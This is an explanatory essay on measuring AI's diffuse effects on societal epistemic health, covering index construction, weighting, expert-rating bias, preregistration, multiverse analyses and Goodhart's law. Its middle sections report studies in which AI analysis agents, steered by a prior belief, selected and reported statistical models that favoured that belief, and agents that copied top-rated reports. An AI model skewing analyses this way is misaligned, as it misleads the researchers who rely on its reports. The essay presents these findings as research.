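A survey can show individuals steadily improving while the group becomes more likely to be wrong. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they reach their views independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which is right 90 percent of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the majority is now also right only 90 percent of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes. And when the chatbot is wrong, there is no disagreement to give anyone a reason to check.

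The majority's accuracy starts to fall well before everyone uses the chatbot. If only 20 of the 101 people follow it, average individual accuracy rises to 66 percent, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 93 percent. Real groups differ from this example. People were never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and copy their friends, and different companies' chatbots won't always make the same mistakes. If members' views already depended heavily on one another, a more accurate shared source could improve the group's accuracy too. The example is still a good reason to measure variety separately from accuracy, because an average of individual scores can't show whether people are making the same mistakes.

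### How Labarre built and tested his index

Labarre's index uses surveys of 36,775 people in 20 Western democracies. For each country, he averaged people's answers about false information, distrust and confusion, then added the three averages. Hungary ranked as the most vulnerable country, with a score of 3.92, and the United States ranked fourth, with 2.47. Denmark had the second-lowest score, at −4.72.

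He tested the index in several ways:

- The three parts are consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between the parts, was 0.81. For three parts on a common scale, alpha is 3r / (1 + 2r), where r is the average correlation, so r is about 0.59.
- The ranking agrees closely with one based on *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, an earlier framework for comparing countries. The rank correlation is 0.92, although both rankings take trust in the news media into account, so part of the agreement is built in.
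- Scores differ significantly between the groups of countries in three older classifications of media systems. Northern European countries generally do best.
- Most of the expected relationships with politics appeared. Countries with wider ideological divisions were more vulnerable, and those with more parties less so. He also expected more vulnerability where people strongly dislike rival parties, but the main models didn't support this.

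The models with these political characteristics explained 76 to 77 percent of the variation between countries, but with 20 countries, even six unrelated characteristics would explain about a third of it by chance (6/19).

More importantly, none of these tests compares the index with what people believe. All three parts measure perceptions. If a school taught its pupils to spot false stories, they would notice more of them, and the score on the first part would get worse. A chatbot that made people feel well informed would improve the score on the third part even if it misled them.

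The index also compares countries at a single point in time, and Labarre says his data can't show how stable it is from year to year. Measuring AI's effects would require knowing that stability. But the surveys date from before ChatGPT, so they could serve as a baseline if someone asked the same questions again. Comparing trends in America and Europe would need extra care because the American answers come from different surveys.

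### Scales and indices

Labarre reports that the three parts are well correlated, but correlation is a suitable test for only some measures. It suits a scale, where the items all reflect one underlying trait. Anxiety makes people sleep badly, worry and sweat, so answers to questions about these symptoms should correlate. If one question is missing, the others still measure anxiety.

In an index, the parts make up the concept. A household's wealth, for example, includes its savings and the value of its home. Families who have just bought a home may have few savings, so savings and home value can be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated, but both are still part of wealth. Removing one because it doesn't correlate with the other would change what the index measures.

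Labarre's measure is partly an index and partly a scale. He adds up problems he calls distinct, as one would for an index, but he also treats the high alpha as a sign that they reflect the same construct, as one would for a scale. If it is an index, alpha is little evidence of its validity. If it is a scale, the correlations support its validity, but they might come from general discontent that affects every answer. Campbell and Fiske's warning about measures that share a method applies here, because all three parts are based on survey answers.

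The six parts above are better suited to an index because there is no reason to expect accuracy and variety to rise together, and AI may well make them diverge. The researcher therefore has to show that each part is valid on its own and that together they cover the concept.

### How weights can reverse a result

To combine the parts, the researcher has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose she puts three of them on scales from 0 to 100 and measures them before and after chatbots became common. (These numbers are invented.)

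| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Variety of sources | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Checking without AI | 55 | 52 | −3 |
| Index with equal weights | 55 | 54 | −1 |
| Index with half the weight on accuracy | 56.25 | 57 | +0.75 |

If the three parts of the index are weighted equally, epistemic health has declined. If accuracy counts for half and the other two parts for a quarter each, the same data show an improvement. When the other two parts share the remaining weight equally, the index rises if accuracy gets more than three-sevenths of the weight, or about 43 percent. A researcher cannot determine from the data whether accuracy deserves 40 percent or 50.

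Even with equal weights, the index depends on how the analyst constructs the scales. Suppose accuracy and variety each get half the weight, and variety falls from 50 to 44. If the analyst decides that the range from worst to best variety is only half as wide as she had assumed, the six-point fall becomes a twelve-point fall, and the index goes down. Averaging also assumes that a gain in one part can make up for a loss in another. Someone who thinks a society is only as healthy as its weakest part would ignore the average and report the drop from 50 to 44 on the original scale.

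### One number or several

The best argument for a single index is that problems can add up. Labarre argues that researchers have studied false information, distrust and confusion separately and missed what they mean together. A country might get slightly worse on all six parts, each by too little to attract notice, while the total clearly falls. A single number also makes it easier to compare countries or study what correlates with epistemic health. And if a researcher fixes the formula in advance, she can't later emphasize whichever part supports her argument.

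But an index can stay stable while large changes in its parts cancel out, as in the invented example. Different parts also call for different remedies, and the total doesn't show which is needed. Better information might improve accuracy, for example, while a loss of variety might call for support for local newspapers. Choosing the weights also requires a judgement about what matters most.

Total scores from existing indices should be read cautiously. Esser, Solis, Chan and colleagues from the International Panel on the Information Environment compared ten indices in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (2026). Most rely on proxies, such as a country's institutions or people's perceptions. The review concludes that the scores can help compare countries but don't estimate how much disinformation there is, and recommends using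 several complementary measures.

Missing data can affect an index's score as much as the choice of weights. Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index (2026) scores AI developers on how much the people affected by them can shape their decisions, and it weights four areas equally. OpenAI had the highest score in a pilot, 0.32 out of 1, but evidence was available for only about 40 percent of the indicators. If the gaps are spread evenly across the four areas, the score would be about 0.13 with every unknown counted as zero and 0.73 with every unknown counted as one. The index is designed to publish this range, along with the score for each area and the share of indicators with evidence.

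A researcher should report the parts of epistemic health before any total, because the parts may move in opposite directions and nobody agrees on how to weight them. She can still add a total if she shows how it changes under other reasonable weights. For example, she might report that people became more accurate but relied on fewer sources and got worse at checking claims on their own, and that whether epistemic health improved overall depends on how much one values accuracy.

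### What the dispute over democracy teaches

A researcher could ask experts to rate a society's epistemic health every year instead of measuring each part of it. Political scientists have long measured democracy this way, but they disagree about whether the ratings reliably show change.

Ratings of democracy from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) and the organisation Freedom House show a modest worldwide decline in the decade up to 2021. Both depend heavily on expert judgement. V-Dem works with about 4,200 country experts, according to *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) instead uses objective indicators, meaning facts on which qualified people with the same information would agree.

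They found little sign of a decline. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders did not try to evade term limits more often. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail since about 2000 but fewer murdered since about 2008. When Little and Meng combined a dozen indicators into a simple index, it generally kept rising after 2000, while the expert ratings fell.

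One possible explanation is that the experts changed. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are stricter than others, but it assumes that their standards stay the same over time. If they all read more news about countries where democracy is collapsing, they may start to judge every country more harshly. In that case,

change in average rating = real change + change in shared bias

Expert ratings of democracy may differ from objective indicators because the experts share a bias, or because leaders now weaken democracy in subtler ways that the indicators miss. Little and Meng think bias explains at least some of the difference, but they can't rule out the second explanation. Asking more experts reduces random error but not a bias they share.

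Researchers from V-Dem replied that the answer depends on how one defines and measures the contested concept of democracy. Little and Meng's indicators mostly concern elections and largely leave out civil liberties, so they could miss a loss of other freedoms while elections remain competitive. The V-Dem researchers also pointed out gaps in the data and problems with using the new index for individual countries.

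Other researchers tested for bias using a regular survey of experts on American democracy. Experts who took part often were hardly more alarmed than those who rarely did, and those active in online debates about democracy were not clearly more pessimistic than the rest. This is good evidence that a few alarmists aren't driving the results, but weaker evidence against a shift that affects all experts, because comparing experts with one another can't reveal a shift they share.

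*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) combined the two approaches by using observable facts to predict the experts' ratings. It found a decline that began later and was smaller than some of the original ratings suggest. Little and Meng (2024) note in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that all sides agree democracy is getting worse in at least some countries. Weights mattered in this dispute too. When Little and Meng weighted countries by population, their index fell from around 2018, but the fall largely disappeared when they left out India and China.

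Ratings of epistemic health would be at least as vulnerable to shared bias. A panel of experts who read about deepfakes every week could easily give their country a lower score each year even if nothing else had changed. Respondents to Labarre's survey may also report seeing more false information because the news keeps warning them about it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking experts narrower questions, such as how many days a government took to correct a particular false statement. They can also have the experts rate each year the same written description of the country as it was in 2021, which is the same precaution as having an LLM relabel old comments.

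Objective indicators also have blind spots. A count of newspapers wouldn't show that people had stopped reading beyond an AI summary. Democratic Erosion (2024), a guide to measuring the decline of democracy, recommends both expert ratings and more objective data for following trends, and records of individual events for seeing how a decline happens. For epistemic health, one such event would be the run-up to the 2024 riots in Southport, England, when official information came late and false stories about an attacker's identity spread in the meantime. If expert ratings fall while all the objective indicators hold steady, the researcher should first check whether the experts' standards have changed, and then examine events like this one for a harm that her indicators don't cover.

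## Choosing among rival measures and reporting the result

A researcher with several measures of a diffuse effect can often find one that supports what she already believed. Working in a fixed order is her main protection against this:

1. List the candidate measures, with a reason for each.
2. Fix the validity tests, their thresholds and one main analysis.
3. Run the tests, then estimate the change with every measure that passes.
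4. Report the full range of estimates and state what the data cannot show.

The list should include measures that are expensive to collect. If every candidate comes from the forum's archive, the best of them will look good even if it is poor. Our researcher could pay readers to restate each author's reason in their own words, or survey members about what they expect of one another. She may only be able to afford this for 300 comments, but that is enough to reveal a large disagreement between the expensive measures and the cheap ones.

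### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a public archive before seeing the results. The researcher's plan would list her candidate measures, her tests, the model and prompt for any LLM annotation, and the smallest change that matters. It should also include what she will do if no measure passes the tests. She can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that she did.

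An experiment with AI agents shows why the order matters. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a dataset and a question, such as whether social media affects adolescents' mental health. They told some agents to believe in an effect and others to doubt it, but asked all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one model to report.

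In the first round, believers and sceptics got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they saw more results, and again when they chose what to report. On the social media question, believers ended up reporting larger effects. Reviewers could not have caught this by looking for mistakes, because 86 percent of the reports across all four questions passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and 78 percent of those won approval from most of their reviewers.

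Preregistration works less well for existing data. The psychologist Amy Orben points out in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, that researchers can't convincingly show they hadn't already looked at a dataset that anyone can download. Our researcher has this problem, since she counted "because" in the archive before she had a definition. She could preregister an analysis of future comments, such as those from the next six months, but these can't replace the 2021 baseline.

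A plan also commits her to one route through the data when others may be just as defensible.

### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs all the defensible combinations of choices, called specifications, instead of just one. If she has two valid measures, three definitions of a reason, two ways of handling deleted comments and the choice of including or excluding new members, she has 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. A specification curve plots the 24 estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices used for each one below it, so readers can see which choices change the result.

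Orben describes an early use of the method by Simonsohn and colleagues, who re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications. Most produced estimates in the claimed direction, but few were statistically significant. Taken together, the results were no stronger than one would expect if the names made no difference.

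Orben applied the method to digital technology and adolescent well-being, in work she also published with Andrew Przybylski in 2019. She used three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Earlier researchers had combined the survey questions in many different ways, so she allowed any combination of the well-being questions.

| Survey | Defensible specifications | Median association |
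|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 603,979,752 | −0.032 |

Orben ran 20,004 of the 604 million British specifications because running all of them would have taken too long. In the first survey, adolescents whose technology use was one standard deviation higher typically scored 0.035 standard deviations lower on well-being. She concluded that technology use explains at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, probably too little to justify a change in policy. In the British data, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being than technology use did.

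The 0.4 percent is the highest of the medians for the three surveys, and some kinds of technology use explained more. Hours of social media use, for example, explained 0.9 percent in the median British specification. The median association also depended on who rated the adolescents' well-being. It was −0.046 when adolescents rated their own and almost exactly zero when their caregivers did.

Critics later re-ran the curves on the same surveys, but separated social media from television and other screen time, and girls from boys. They gave each well-being scale equal weight so that a scale with many parts couldn't dominate, and dropped control variables that technology might itself affect. If social media makes a girl less close to her parents, for example, holding closeness constant hides part of the harm. Among girls, they found median associations between social media use and mental health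 of −0.11 to −0.24. Squaring these gives roughly 1 to 6 percent of the variation in mental health.

The critics' choices are sensible for the question most parents have, which is about social media rather than television. But the critics made them after Orben's results were public, and they highlight the group and activity with a strong association. Neither analysis shows causation, because unhappy girls may turn to social media more. The two sides mostly disagree about which measures belong on the list, and a specification curve can't settle that. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) still describes adolescent mental health as the centre of the "fiercest scientific debate" about social media.

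A curve can also show whether someone's preferred result is unusual. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the chance that a defensible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They calculate it by doubling the share of analyses at or beyond the reported result in the nearer tail. In *Improving Transparency*, the specifications that an earlier, more alarming paper had used for social media fell at about the 12th percentile. That gives an m-value of roughly 0.24, so the earlier paper's result was on the negative side but not extreme. Like the curve, the m-value depends on which analyses are included.

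### How far analysts differ

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) describes how 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams used the same data on 146,028 pairs of players and referees, but their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

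The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither expertise nor other analysts' ratings of each team's methods explained the spread of results. Team leaders' initial beliefs were only weakly related to their results, with a correlation of 0.14 that could easily be due to chance.

The full range and the count of significant results both somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The two highest estimates were extremely imprecise, and 22 of the 29 lay between 1.10 and 1.48. But every team had to use red cards as the outcome. Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* raises the question of what would have happened if the teams could have picked other refereeing decisions. Researchers studying epistemic health can choose their outcome, so they will probably differ more.

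The football study covered one question. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) had at least five analysts independently re-examine one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

Recruiting dozens of teams is slow, but AI agents can now do much of the teams' work. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each run of an agent. The low price also makes it easier to search for a preferred answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told some agents that a hypothesis was implausible, told others to look for support for it, and encouraged a last group to try analyses until one worked. The share of agents who declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the first and last groups, depending on the dataset.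 Merely telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible had a much smaller effect.

A researcher who uses agents to build a multiverse should therefore stop the agents from choosing analyses based on the results. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, an agent fixes the list of specifications before any agent estimates an alternative, and no agent checks its own work. A fixed list can still leave out something important. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytical decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work didn't fit their list of categories, and one of these decisions changed a conclusion.

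### Why averaging doesn't rescue poor measures

When measures disagree, it is tempting to average them and hope that the errors cancel out. Whether they do depends on how similar the errors are. If k measures each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging ten measures cuts the variance by 90 percent if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 45 percent if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand measures can't cut it by more than half. Measures of AI's effects may well have similar errors, since many inexpensive ones give higher scores to longer, more fluent text.

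In the invented example from the section on validity, the average change across all five candidate measures is about +0.13 standard deviations, which is higher than the estimate from either measure that passed the tests. If the researcher added ten more word lists that behaved like her count of words such as "because", the average would rise to about +0.18, even though she would have learned nothing new about reason-giving.

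The median of a specification curve has the same weakness. In Orben's full list of British specifications, two-thirds used caregivers' reports, because the caregivers' questionnaire had 25 usable questions, one more than the adolescents', and each extra question doubles the number of possible combinations. The 20,004 specifications she ran were split almost equally between caregivers' and adolescents' reports, but a median over all 604 million would have given more weight to the caregivers' reports, which showed almost no association.

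*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) uses an independent agent to judge whether each analytical choice is valid before anyone sees an estimate, and discards the invalid ones. This costs tens of dollars per paper. When Gao and Xiao applied it to ten published studies, the direction of the effect mostly held up, but statistical significance often did not.

Gao and Xiao's pilot study also gives a reason not to treat agreement as evidence. In the study, 150 AI agents analysed the same market data. Written feedback from other agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced the spread, but largely because they copied what they had read.

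### Agreeing on what would change one's mind

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a way to resolve scientific conflicts by testing competing predictions. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the participants try to specify in advance which results would falsify their own theory, or at least reduce their confidence in it.

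Suppose one researcher thinks chatbots are eroding reason-giving and another thinks they are improving it. Each of them names a measure that she would trust even if it went against her, and they write down how likely they consider each result:

| Change in the share of comments with a reason | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than three points | 60% | 10% |
| Changes by three points or less | 30% | 40% |
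| Rises by more than three points | 10% | 50% |

A clear fall is six times as likely on the pessimist's view. Someone who started out undecided between the two views should therefore, after seeing a clear fall, think the pessimist is right with a probability of 60 / (60 + 10), or 86 percent. A small change would hardly help to decide between the views, since both sides consider it fairly likely. If the two sides expect that outcome, they should look for another test before spending any money. They may also disagree about the measure, for instance because the pessimist refuses to count reasons that a chatbot supplied. Their dispute is then at least partly about the concept, and more data won't settle it.

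Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a recent project with 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Their disagreement is much harder to resolve than a question about a forum, because they can't wait for the outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a separate tournament in which specialists and skilled forecasters discussed such risks for four months. Although they had incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much. When two sides disagree about a diffuse effect, they can at least choose something they will be able to measure within a year or two.

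### When people act on the measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Dell and Rambachan apply this to construct validity, arguing that a measure may be valid as a description but stop being valid once decisions depend on it, because people change their behaviour in response. They add that AI may worsen this by making some measures cheap enough to use everywhere in real time.

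Suppose the forum starts putting comments that the classifier marks as reasoned at the top of each thread. Members soon notice that writing "there are several reasons for this" moves their comments up, even if no reasons follow. The share of comments marked as reasoned rises from 30 to 50 percent, while human coders find reasons in 32 percent. The classifier hasn't changed, but it no longer reliably separates reasoned comments from the rest. Publicity alone can have a similar effect, as when writers dropped "delve" after it became known as a sign of AI.

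The researcher can take three precautions:

- She can rotate measures, drawing each year's from a pool that has passed her tests, so that people can't adapt to one of them.
- She can hold a measure back from publication and from any decision. If the public measure rises and the hidden one doesn't, people are probably gaming the public one. To show that she didn't invent the hidden measure afterwards, she can deposit a sealed, dated description and release it later.
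- She can recheck validity on a schedule, for example by hand-coding 500 new comments a year and repeating her tests. She should do so immediately if a platform begins to use her measure.

Changing measures breaks the time series. Suppose the old measure gives 30 percent in 2026 and the new one gives 36 percent for the same comments. In 2028 the new measure gives 48 percent. To continue the old series, a researcher could subtract the six-point difference from the 2028 figure, which gives 42 percent, or multiply it by 30/36, which gives 40 percent. The increase since 2026 is then either 12 points or 10, and one year of overlap isn't enough to determine which is right.

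Both conversions also assume that the old measure still worked in 2026. If people had already started gaming it, she would carry the error into the new series, so it is better to run a second measure from the start than to look for one when the first fails.

### When a convenient measure is good enough

A convenient measure can serve as an early warning. A daily count of reason words costs almost nothing, and the researcher can use a sudden jump to decide when to pay for hand coding. False alarms waste some money, but they do little harm if she doesn't report the jump as a finding.

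A measure that undercounts can still provide a lower bound. If 4 percent of comments carry a voluntary label saying that a chatbot helped write them, and hardly anyone adds the label falsely, then at least about 4 percent involved a chatbot. But an increase in labels might only mean that people had become more open about using chatbots.

Finally, a researcher can check the convenient measure against a better one on a random subsample, and even a small subsample helps. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 100 human labels alone produced false positives in about 10 percent of cases, far less often than mixing in uncorrected LLM labels did. But if 30 percent of 100 sampled comments contain a reason, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, too wide to detect a small change.

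Sometimes the right conclusion is that nobody can measure the effect yet. This happens when no measure passes the tests, when the results from the valid measures are consistent with an important change in either direction, or when nobody recorded the baseline needed to test the claim. A claim about AI's effect also requires a credible estimate of what would have happened without AI. Our researcher might report that her two valid measures give conflicting results on whether reasons became more common, that nobody knows what members expected of each other in 2021, and that she can't separate AI's influence from other changes on the forum.

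Such a report shouldn't reassure anyone that AI has had no effect. It should say which data would answer the question, and researchers should start collecting those data now where possible. For example, a survey of members' expectations today can be the baseline for 2030.

### A checklist for published claims

- **Concept:** Does the study define what it claims to measure, and does the headline use the same definition?
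- **Choice of measure:** Why did the researchers choose this measure, and which alternatives did they test?
- **Validity:** Did they compare it with something collected by a different method, using data from both before and after AI arrived?
- **Timing:** Did they fix the measures and the main analysis before seeing the results?
- **Range:** Do they report every valid measure, and does the conclusion hold for all of them?
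- **Size:** Is the effect large enough to matter, and does the margin of error include mistakes in labelling?
- **Cause:** What would have happened without AI, and how do they know?
- **Incentives:** Could anyone have gained by changing the number without changing what it stands for?
- **Limits:** Do they say what the data cannot show, and does the conclusion respect that?
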